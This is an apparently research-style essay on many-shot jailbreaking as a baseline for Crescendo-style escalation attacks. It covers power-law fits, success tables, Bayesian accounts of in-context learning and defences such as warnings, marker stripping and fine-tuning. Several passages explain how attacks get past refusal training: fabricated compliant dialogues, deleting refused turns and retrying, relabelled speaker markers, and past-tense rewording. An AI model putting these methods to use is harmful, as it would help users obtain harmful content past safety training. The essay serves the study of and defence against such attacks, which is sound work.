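# Many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline for multi-turn escalation attacks

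## Two ways to shift a model through its context, and the question between them

A large language model continues text. Given a passage, it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of a word (a token), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Chatbots work the same way. The passage is a transcript of the conversation, with labels marking each turn as the user's or the assistant's. The model uses this transcript to write the next assistant turn.

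A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Early in 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay. A little over a year later some held a million or more, according to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

The text in a model's context window affects what it writes next. If a prompt contains several English sentences, each with its French translation, and ends on a new English sentence, the model will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model picks up a pattern from its input, but its parameters, the numbers set during training, don't change. Each example in the prompt is called a shot. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the first model to show this ability clearly.

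Before releasing the raw text-continuer, developers train it further to act as a helpful assistant and to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. This refusal training makes harmful answers unlikely but does not necessarily remove the knowledge behind them. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give such an answer anyway. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which a judge (mostly another language model) finds that the target model complied.

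### Many-shot jailbreaking and escalation

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used in-context learning to counteract refusal training. They used an instruction-following model with no refusal training to write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the real request at the end and sent it all to the target model as a single query. The target model thus received a fabricated conversation in which the assistant had already answered every earlier question.

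Against Claude 2.0, five such pairs had no effect, while 256 worked consistently on several kinds of harmful request. The harmful answer becomes more likely as the number of shots grows, following a power law, and harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve. Anthropic therefore describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. The examples need not match the subject of the request. When the request concerned deception, examples from every other category worked about as well as matching ones, although examples only about discrimination failed. Ordinary chat websites do not let users write the assistant's side of the history, so the basic attack requires a developer API.

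An escalation attack is a real conversation, with no fabricated turns, that starts with harmless requests and moves in small steps towards one that the model would refuse if it came first. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan developed the best-known version, Crescendo, at Microsoft and described it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The user opens with a harmless question about the general subject. Later requests refer back to the model's latest reply and ask for more of it, or for the same thing in another form. The user's messages barely mention the goal, and the objectionable material comes from the model's replies.

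Crescendo also exists as an automated tool, in which a second language model writes the user's side. This model reads each reply before writing the next request, for up to ten rounds, and another model checks whether the target has refused. After a refusal, the tool deletes the question from the target's history and tries a different one, while the attacking model keeps a record of the failure. The tool can do this up to ten times in a run. Until it reaches that limit, the target is continuing a conversation in which the assistant appears to have complied with every request.

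The two attacks differ in six respects that bear on the comparison.

| | Many-shot jailbreaking | Escalation (Crescendo) |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the assistant turns | Another model, or the attacker | The target model itself |
| Whether harm rises gradually | No; the pairs stand in random order | Yes, from harmless to harmful |
| How harmful each turn is | Every pair shows the unwanted behaviour | Little or no harm until the last turns |
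| Whether the attacker adapts and retries | No; the prompt is complete before the target receives it | Yes; each request builds on the last reply, and refused questions disappear |
| Whether the turns share the target's topic | Often, though a varied mix of other topics also works | Yes, from the opening question |
| How many turns there are | Up to 256 pairs | At most ten rounds |

All six change together, so a gap in success between the attacks can't be attributed to any one row of the table. But the many-shot prompt is a useful baseline because it has no gradual build-up, none of the target's own words and no feedback from the target, so its effect must come from the examples. If we know how far a given number of examples shifts a model, we can ask whether a ten-round conversation shifts it further than we would expect from its contents alone, and so whether escalation has any effect beyond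 that of the accumulated context.

### Four explanations

Two of the candidate answers have established names, which come from *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a "systematization of knowledge" that sorts the existing multi-turn attacks and tests a few of them. The accumulation hypothesis is that attacks succeed because of the volume of context, however the attacker arranges it. The organization hypothesis is that the sequence of turns also contributes to success, even when the volume stays fixed.

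Accumulation has the better-developed theory. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat in-context learning as the gathering of evidence about which persona is speaking. Suppose there are two candidates, the default assistant and some target persona. Then

log odds of the target persona = log odds before any examples + weight of evidence in the examples,

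where the weight of evidence measures how much better the examples fit the target persona than the default one. In their model this weight grows with the number of examples, each new one counting for somewhat less than the last, and their order does not enter. If conversations worked like that, a rising sequence of requests would do no more than the same turns in a shuffle. The formula also allows for abrupt change. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answers to personality questions shifted slowly at first, then fast, then levelled off, all within 128 examples. So a model that seems to flip late in a conversation may only have crossed the steep part of a smooth curve.

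However, "volume" is ambiguous because it could mean the length of the context or the number of relevant examples in it. Either could weaken refusals, and the accumulation hypothesis covers both. A many-shot prompt accumulates examples of compliance with harmful requests, while a Crescendo conversation accumulates a fairly small amount of mostly harmless text on a related subject.

On the organization view, early turns change what a later request means. Li and colleagues describe later requests as inheriting the apparent legitimacy of earlier ones, so a question that would look alarming on its own reads as the next step in a history lesson. This is plausible, since many follow-up requests make no sense without the turn before them. It has been hard to check because, according to the same systematization, attacks that organize their turns more carefully also tend to produce longer conversations.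 Its experiments, which try to hold the amount of context fixed, support the organization view.

A third explanation concerns authorship. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that Crescendo exploits a model's tendency to follow patterns and to attend to recent text, especially text it generated itself. They compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The analogy is loose, because a person remembers having agreed, whereas a language model receives a transcript in which its own turns and forged ones carry the same label. If authorship matters, it is presumably through wording, since a model's own replies are in its own style and are the kind of thing it would write, while forged replies may not be. In a later article, *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) also credit "the cumulative effect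 of the conversation", which is close to the accumulation hypothesis.

The remaining possibility, perhaps the most underrated, is that escalation attacks succeed because they get many tries. An attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, even if nothing about the model's state changes between attempts. The reported success rate therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured per run or per task. Against GPT-4, automated Crescendo succeeded in 56% of runs on average, but at least once in ten runs on 98% of the tasks.

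Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much of the success of five multi-turn attacks depends on this kind of search. They first ran each attack as its inventors intended, with up to 50 exchanges, and then limited all of them to ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. ActorBreaker, an attack that can switch between several lines of approach, fell from 65% to 31% against GPT-4o. Crescendo's success rate changed by at most five percentage points across four target models, and it rose against GPT-4o. Crescendo therefore does not depend on large-scale search. But three retries per turn still allow much more search than the single query of a many-shot prompt, so the result limits the search explanation without ruling it out. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, who also regard multi-turn attacks as adaptive search, found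 that once an attack has succeeded, about half of its queries are enough on average to reach the same point again.

The choice of judge can also distort comparisons between attacks. When Zhang and colleagues required three different judges to agree, the success rate of an attack called Foot-In-The-Door against GPT-4o dropped from 87% to 18%, while Crescendo's dropped from 74% to 65%. If two papers report different success rates for two attacks, the difference may come from the judges they used.

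Each of these explanations could account for part of a real conversation's effect. The practical question is how much of that effect is left for organization, authorship and search to explain after subtracting what accumulation predicts.

### What depends on the answer

The question bears on a larger claim, that a conversation can gradually change the character a language model is playing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the underlying idea that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a jailbreak might work by bringing out a different character. Researchers also speak of persona drift, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines as a gradual movement, during an interaction, away from the personality the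 provider specified.

Some people have gone further and proposed a ratchet, a shift that is easier to cause than to undo. The idea goes back to *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 forum post named after the roguish double of a video-game hero. It claimed that the opposites of a model's intended character are attractor states, which the model can fall into and tends not to leave. The argument is that a polite reply fits both a good character and a bad one in disguise, so it rules out neither, while an openly malicious reply rules out the good one. One commenter found this argument "a bit suspect". A later post, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, named the claim the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture and set it aside as distinct from the effect itself.

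A shuffled set of fabricated examples can get a model to drop its refusals without gradual escalation. Escalation attacks such as Crescendo therefore may not be evidence of a ratchet, even though the model gives way a little at a time and ends up somewhere it would not have gone directly. If the amount and content of the context explain the result, the attack is another case of in-context learning and adds no separate support for a ratchet. There could still be a ratchet, because even a model that treats its context as evidence could be moved further by one harmful turn than one harmless turn moves it back. Testing this requires trying to bring the model back after an attack succeeds, and attacks normally stop at that point.

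The limited evidence from ordinary conversations gives the idea little support. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the internal activity of three open models, found that a model's distance from its usual assistant character depended mainly on the latest user message and much less on where the model had been a turn earlier. Earlier turns still have some influence, because the latest message is a product of the conversation so far.

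Researchers have seldom run the two attacks side by side, in part because they classify them separately. Li and colleagues count an attack as multi-turn only if it involves at least two queries with real responses, or several coordinated conversations, and they explicitly exclude "single prompts containing fabricated dialogues". That boundary is sensible for a survey of interactive attacks, but it leaves many-shot jailbreaking out of the 45 methods they classify. Comparing success rates from separate papers is no substitute for testing the attacks together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published rates even among multi-turn attacks, because the studies use different sets of harmful tasks, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. The original Crescendo study did run both kinds of attack, including a many-shot prompt among those it used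 for comparison.

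## How success grows with the number of fabricated examples

Many-shot jailbreaking is useful as a baseline only if a given number of examples shifts the model's behavior by a predictable amount. Anil and colleagues found that the shift is predictable over a wide range of prompt lengths. They had to measure the probability of a harmful answer to see this, because counts of successful attacks stay near zero for the shorter prompts in that range.

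### The formula

They started from harmful questions for which they already had compliant answers. They placed n fabricated pairs in front of each question and calculated how probable the prepared answer was as the model's next turn. Their measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. An answer that the model is certain to give scores 0, an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance scores about 6.9, and one with a one-in-a-million chance scores about 13.8. Averaged over many questions, the scores followed a power law:

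expected negative log-likelihood = C n^(−α) + K

C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, and the exponent α sets how quickly it becomes more likely as the attacker adds shots. K is the floor that the curve approaches as the number of shots grows.

If K is zero, taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α log n

When K is zero, this is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −α and intercept log C, its height at one shot. Doubling the number of shots divides the score by 2^α, whether the prompt grows from 4 shots to 8 or from 128 to 256. If K is above zero, the line levels off, and the harmful answer never becomes certain.

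To see the curve as an attacker would, suppose these invented values: C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, and the harmful answer is a single word.

| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

The score halves at every row, and each halving is an equal step on the line, even at low shot counts where harmful answers are rare. Someone who sent this model a hundred one-shot prompts would probably see no harmful answers, and with four-shot prompts might see one or two, so they could easily conclude, wrongly, that the attack only starts to work at about 16 shots. Claude 2.0 showed the same pattern. Its log-likelihoods on policy-breaking requests followed a power law between 1 and 64 shots, although it complied with at most about 1% of the requests at eight shots or fewer.

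Changes inside the models also seem to begin early. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the internal activity of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as they added harmful examples before a fixed harmful question. With one example, the activity resembled the models' usual response to harmful prompts. With 16, it resembled their response to harmless ones, and the results for two, four and eight examples fell in order between these. This comparison uses a two-dimensional plot of activity that has thousands of dimensions, so it can't show everything that changed, but it fits a gradual shift better than a sudden one.

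The score does have limits. It concerns one particular wording, and a model can comply in countless other words, so for a paragraph-long answer nobody can read a success rate straight off the curve. The simple formula also breaks down at zero shots, where n^(−α) is infinite. Strictly speaking, C describes a prompt with one example, though Anil and colleagues use the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves with none. In an appendix they try a bounded version,

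C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

which stays finite at zero shots and starts to fall noticeably once n is comparable to the extra constant n_c. It described an older family of models well even at small n, as a formula with an additional adjustable number often will. The choice matters for the comparison with escalation, because a ten-round conversation falls in the low range where the two versions can differ most.

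### Tests on the models of 2023

Anil and colleagues used three sets of questions. The first contained four categories of requests that break AI companies' usage policies. The second contained yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third paired 568 harmless questions that people had written for an earlier project with insulting answers, so that only the tone of the reply was unwanted.

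To detect compliance with the policy-breaking requests, they gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it classify each response. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 2,000 test cases. These were the success rates against Claude 2.0:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
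| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

At 205 shots, the longest prompt in the table, Claude 2.0 still refused most of the violent or hateful requests, so the paper's description of 256 shots as working "consistently" is generous. However, the attack's success rates were still rising, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens.

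The other two sets needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, about 128 shots brought the rate of undesirable answers close to 100% in every model tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B), so the weakness was not limited to one company's training. The number of examples needed depends on the behavior requested, since even 205 did not make Claude 2.0 comply with violent or hateful requests half the time.

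Another part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They used 200 of its requests, drew the fabricated pairs from responses that HarmBench's developers had published, and had GPT-4 judge the results. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the requests. The best previous result on that model among the benchmark's comparable attacks was 2%, from PAIR, a method in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Phrasing the examples in the style of other jailbreaks raised the many-shot rate to about 40%. The team calls this an unofficial replication, which seems fair because the code and data were new but the organisation was the same.

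### What moves the intercept and what moves the exponent

With K at zero, the formula can be turned round to give the number of shots needed to bring the score down to some level L:

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

If a developer doubles C, an attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many shots, which is four times as many when the exponent α is 0.5 and sixteen times as many when it is 0.25. This may be enough protection if the context window is short. But an attacker with enough room can always compensate by adding shots, unless the exponent is zero and extra shots have no effect. Anil and colleagues therefore tested which changes affect the intercept and which affect the exponent.

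On the insult questions, the researchers changed the format by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating the labels into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the line's intercept but left its slope much the same. The unusual formats seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because the models' safety training had used only the standard labels. When the researchers relabelled the speakers as "banana" and "orange", the model's internal representation of these words came to resemble its representation of the standard labels within a few turns.

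Adding a second jailbreak to each example can also lower the intercept, and so shorten the prompt an attacker needs. But the effects of the two jailbreaks don't always add together. One addition, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to produce compliance, made harmful answers far more likely when there were no examples but had a much smaller effect when there were many. Anil and colleagues suspect that the string worked only at the position in the prompt for which the algorithm had optimised it.

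Model size affected the exponent within the Claude 2.0 family. On many tasks, larger models learned faster from the examples and needed fewer of them to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, so the more capable model may also be easier to attack in this way. However, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an older family of models fitted a formula with the same exponent at every size. That formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

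Safety training mostly affected the curve's intercept. Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for them. Both made the harmful answer less likely at the start of the curve, but additional shots were as effective as before.

The researchers then trained models specifically against the attack. For supervised training, they used prompts with up to ten shots, each prompt followed by a harmless answer, and then tested the model with up to 30 shots. Again the intercept rose and the exponent barely moved. When the examples in the prompt were harmless, the exponent fell to zero, because the model had already learned to give harmless answers. Harmful examples still made it more likely to give harmful ones. Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts, tried on a smaller version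 of Claude 2.0, also left the exponent for harmful answers intact.

### Whether the examples must match the request

An attacker who wants dangerous information often can't write realistic examples of it, so it matters whether examples on other subjects work. The test with requests about deception was the most favourable case. Varied examples from other categories worked there, although examples about discrimination alone did not. Anil and colleagues repeated the test for all four categories, each time leaving out examples from the request's own category. This weakened the attack in most categories, but it still grew steadily stronger with more shots. Matching examples also helped somewhat on HarmBench, mainly when there were few of them.

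*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that accept images as well as text, offers a plausible reason why variety should help. It treats harmful examples as evidence, much as Bigelow and colleagues do for personas, but allows for overlap between them. Two examples from the same category partly repeat each other, so examples drawn from more categories provide more evidence than the same number drawn from fewer.

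The experimental support for varied prompts is mixed, however. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared single-topic and varied prompts on the open models Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and found no consistent advantage for variety. They note that their examples came from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without refusal training write new ones. If the attack depends on showing the model something unfamiliar, public examples might all be about equally weak. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, so the safest conclusion is that examples can work across topics, but how much less they help on other topics is uncertain.

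### Why the curve has this shape

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks. They gave the base model behind Claude 2.0, before any training as an assistant, increasing numbers of examples from six question-answering tests, including trivia, logic and common-sense reasoning. If the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, a developer could not simply remove the attack and keep the learning. But the similar curves only suggest a shared mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves. The paper also includes a simplified mathematical model of how the curve might arise. In this model, one component of the network averages information from all the examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, the average stabilizes and the expected success rate approaches its limit, with a gap proportional to 1/n. The researchers left it to others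 to check whether real models work this way.

A power law is also not the only formula that fits. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived another from the idea that a model weighs up which of several patterns its context belongs to. With two patterns, one in which the assistant gives harmful answers and one in which it does not, the probability of a harmful answer after n examples is

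p(n) = (ρ₁ P₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂ P₂^(kn+1)) / (ρ₁ P₁^(kn) + ρ₂ P₂^(kn))

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the weights the model gives to the harmful and harmless patterns before any examples. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of a harmful answer under each pattern, and k measures how much a single example counts. With no examples, the formula gives a weighted average of P₁ and P₂. Each harmful example shifts weight towards the harmful pattern, until p(n) is close to P₁.

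Arora and colleagues fitted this formula and the alternatives to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, using both ordinary tests and harmful requests. The average error was 0.163 for their formula, 0.168 for the power law and 0.164 for the bounded power law, and most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. They do not claim to have shown that language models reason this way.

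The formulas differ more when researchers use them to extrapolate. On small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, the power law 0.062, and the bounded power law 0.114, even though the bounded power law had fitted the complete curves slightly better than the other two. So the bounded power law may predict poorly at several hundred shots, even though it behaves most sensibly at zero.

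Their formula also makes the effect of safety training clearer. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and found that tuning reduced ρ₁, the initial weight on harmful behaviour. Given enough examples, though, the tuned model's weight on the harmful pattern still rose until it levelled off. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' results from different models and a different formula, where training made the harmful answer less likely at the start but didn't stop the model from relearning it from context.

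### Defences that work on the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tested two defences that change the prompt but not the model. The first placed 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attacker's text. Against prompts of 205 shots, this lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. The second put a short warning before the prompt and a reminder after it, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. This lowered the success rate from 61% to 2%.

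A simple tally of examples could explain the first result, because 20 refusals are few beside 205 cases of compliance. It less easily explains the second, in which a few sentences of instruction had more effect than hundreds of examples. This suggests that the content of a piece of text, and perhaps its position, can matter far more than its share of the context. The test did not separate the effect of the warning's wording from that of its position, or measure how often the warning would make a model refuse harmless requests. Anil and colleagues say that those refusals need checking before anyone relies on the warning.

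### Flattening the curve by fine-tuning

None of the training methods in the original study lowered the exponent for harmful answers, but the researchers left open whether a different method could, and in 2025 one did. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, a co-author of the original study, attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 48 shots. They confirmed that harmful answers became more likely with more shots, following a power law, then tried two defences.

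The first defence was input sanitization. Special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and a company that hosts a model can strip them from anything a user submits, which forces the attacker to invent substitutes. The second defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. These included many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer, half with real markers and half with invented ones, along with ordinary conversations and some number puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities.

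Two language models then judged the responses to the longest attacks. The table shows the share they judged appropriate, with a range where the two models' results differed.

| Test set | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first source | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
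| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Fine-tuning both raised and flattened the curve. On the insults, the slope went from −0.013 to about zero, so further examples no longer helped the attacker. On the first set of harmful requests, the curve still fell after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work on those requests at about 256 shots, or some 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context length they used.

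Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the original study to the invented markers in their training data, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may be another reason. Their training prompts contained between 8 and 65 shots, so a 48-shot test fell within the range the model was trained on, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery also suspect that stripping the markers worked partly because their small model could not make sense of the substitutes, which a larger model would be able to do.

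The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a task it could only learn from harmless examples in the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. So even if harmful and harmless in-context learning share a mechanism, a developer can apparently weaken the harmful kind without much damage to the harmless kind, at least in a small model and on the one task that tested this.

### Newer models

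In later tests, success did not always rise smoothly. Kim and colleagues used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens that opened with one of three instructions, some of which encouraged misbehaviour. With these hostile instructions, success peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to that maximum. The results show that a smooth curve for the log-likelihood of one prepared answer need not mean a smooth rise in successful attacks. They don't refute a power law in log-likelihoods, because they are success rates on 50 questions and the hostile instructions are themselves jailbreaks. Arora and colleagues also noticed that many models deteriorate near the end of their context window, and left the last tenth of it out of their fits.

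For models that reason before answering, the attack's success also depends on how long they reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini on arithmetic problems. They inserted many worked examples with wrong answers into a passage that the models were told to ignore. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number, the success rate tended towards zero as the models spent longer reasoning.

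The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on harmful requests against these models. When the researchers reworded the requests in the past tense, the rate reached 25%, and more reasoning did not seem to help. They attributed this to ambiguity, since it was often unclear whether answering a reworded request broke any rule.

A search for research papers and system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, found no many-shot curve for a current frontier model. The newest models it found many-shot tests for were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which Chen and colleagues used to evaluate a defence. They treated the commercial models in their main tests as black boxes that do not reveal token probabilities. Without those probabilities, outside researchers can count successful attacks but can't measure the intercept or the exponent.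 The fitted curves described here all come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

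## What accumulated context predicts for an escalating conversation

If an escalation attack works only through accumulated context, it should shift a model about as far as a similar amount of fabricated dialogue does. The many-shot curve gives the size of that shift. This is the null prediction, the result to expect if escalation itself has no added benefit.

### Turning the curve into a prediction

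The test needs a target model that reveals its token probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Fit the curve to the target model, using requests of the kind to be tested. The constants differ between models and tasks, so a curve borrowed from another model won't do.
2. Choose a final request that the model refuses when asked directly, and one compliant reply to serve as the reference answer.
3. Place n fabricated pairs before the request and calculate the reference answer's negative log-likelihood. Then replace the pairs with an escalating conversation of n turns, keep the request and the answer the same, and calculate it again.
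4. Repeat this with many requests and average the scores, because the curve describes an average.

If L is the average score after the conversations, there are two ways to express the result:

surplus = (C n^(−α) + K) − L

equivalent shots = (C / (L − K))^(1/α)

The surplus is the difference between the log-likelihood the curve predicts and the log-likelihood observed in the conversation. Equivalent shots are the number of fabricated examples that would have made the answer just as likely.

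With the same invented values as before (C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0), the curve predicts a score of 2.83 after 8 shots and 1.0 after 64. If an 8-turn conversation brings the score down to 1.0, its surplus is 1.83, so the reference answer is about six times as probable as accumulation predicts. The conversation is equivalent to 64 shots, or eight fabricated examples per turn. If it had only brought the score down to 4.0, it would be equivalent to four shots, and escalation would have lowered the score less than eight openly harmful examples would.

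Equivalent shots are easier to picture than the surplus, but less stable. If α were 0.4 in this example, the conversation would be equivalent to 181 shots, and if α were 0.6, only 32. The surplus would vary much less, from 2.5 to 1.3. Equivalent shots also depend on the floor, K. If K were 0.5, the same conversation would be equivalent to 256 shots, and a conversation that scored below the floor would have no equivalent. Measuring prompts of 32, 64 and 128 shots directly is therefore safer than extrapolating from short ones.

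The choice of request and answer can also bias the comparison. The last request in a Crescendo conversation often refers back to the model's previous reply, so it makes no sense after a list of unrelated examples. A fair test has to end both prompts with the same self-contained request, which may make the escalation less effective than it would be in practice. The reference answer can favour either prompt. In most of their experiments, Anil and colleagues drew the final question and answer from the same source as the examples, so the examples could teach the model the answer's style as well as compliance. An answer that the target gave at the end of an escalation would instead favour the escalation. Using reference answers from several sources would show how large this bias is.

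### Why the score is not a success rate

Converting a score L into a probability, e^(−L), gives the chance that the model produces one exact wording, which can be far lower than the attack success rate. For example, if a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a 90% chance, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion, even if the model would certainly have complied with different wording.

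Averaging over requests adds another distortion. Suppose the reference answer has a 90% chance for one request and a 0.1% chance for another. The average chance is 45%, but averaging the logarithms of the two chances and converting back gives 3%, because an average of logarithms gives great weight to the requests that the model resists most.

Researchers who can't see token probabilities could instead compare success rates at equal numbers of turns, but the baseline would be very easy to beat. Eight fabricated pairs rarely made Claude 2.0 comply with a policy-breaking request, so almost any eight-turn conversation that sometimes succeeded would look more effective than accumulated context alone.

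### Why order should not matter in the ideal case

The evidence-weighing account of accumulation builds on older Bayesian work on in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model learns during training to infer what kind of document it is reading, because this helps it predict the next word. When the model is later given a list of examples, it infers what they have in common in the same way. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the model settles on the right explanation as the number of examples grows. The proof requires each example to favour that explanation by more than the error that comes from joining unrelated examples into one unnatural text.

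In a jailbreak, the model would be inferring what kind of assistant is speaking. If the turns are independent evidence, the formula for the log odds can be written turn by turn:

log odds of a compliant assistant = starting log odds + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each w is the weight of evidence in one turn. A sum is the same in any order.

The order of the turns doesn't affect the final probability, even when the conversation seems to flip at the end. If the starting log odds are −6 and eight turns contribute 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, the probability of a compliant assistant is still below 1% after four turns and about 5% after six, but reaches 50% after eight. The same turns in any other order would also end at 50%, though an observer might credit the careful build-up.

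Statisticians call data exchangeable if every ordering has the same probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain that a model that learns from independent examples in a Bayesian way must treat them as exchangeable. They add that, under mild conditions, a model that treats examples as exchangeable must be making predictions of the Bayesian form. Many-shot prompts fit the Bayesian account well because their examples are separate exchanges in random order.

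### Where real models depart from the ideal

For an ideal learner with equally informative examples, the evidence grows in proportion to their number, N. To allow for the smaller effect of each new example in real models, Bigelow and colleagues fitted

log odds = b + γ N^(1−d)

where b is the starting log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and d is the discount for repetition. The target persona overtakes the default one when the log odds reach zero, at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−d)) examples. They also shifted the starting odds by altering the model's internal activity, and their predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. This supports the idea of a calculable threshold, but their main tests used short questionnaire answers and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

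Order matters in real models. The small models that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text were sensitive to the order of their examples. Falck and colleagues tested larger models on a related requirement of Bayesian learning. If a Bayesian learner continues a series of data with its own guesses, those guesses contain no new information, so on average they should not change its later predictions. The researchers had GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B continue a series of random zeros and ones. After 50 observed values, most models passed when they added 25 of their own, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they added 100.

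The result is relevant to escalation because the model's own output also accumulates in a conversation. For an ideal learner, only the user's turns would change the odds on average. A real model's odds may also drift in response to its own replies, which could make an escalation look stronger or weaker than its contents warrant. However, the result concerns zeros and ones, so it may not apply to refusals.

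Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not strictly Bayesian but measure how much this worsens their predictions. They gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 random symbols and mixed 1% random guessing into the models' predictions to rule out zero probabilities. The resulting predictions were worse than the Bayesian ones by only 0.011 to 0.039 bits per symbol. So the Bayesian sum can be a good approximation even for a model that is not strictly Bayesian. The approximation still needs to be checked on refusals, where a small shift in odds can change the outcome.

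A fair baseline therefore needs many shuffles. An escalation has one order, so the right comparison is with the scores of individual shuffles, including their spread. Averaging the probabilities across shuffles before taking the logarithm would make the baseline look stronger than a typical shuffle.

Chlon and colleagues also distinguish arbitrary order from meaningful order, and say that only arbitrary order should be averaged away. Order is meaningful in an escalating conversation, because a request to expand on the last reply depends on that reply. A Bayesian learner would weigh such a turn in light of the earlier ones, so the turn's w would change with its position. An order effect in a real conversation would therefore count against the simple sum and in favour of the organization hypothesis, but it would not show that the model had stopped treating its context as evidence.

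### Three ways to match the context

The null prediction depends on what counts as the same amount of context, since the fabricated pairs in a many-shot prompt are all openly harmful, while most turns of an escalation are not. An experimenter could match the two attacks on turns, tokens or harmful content, and each choice gives a different baseline.

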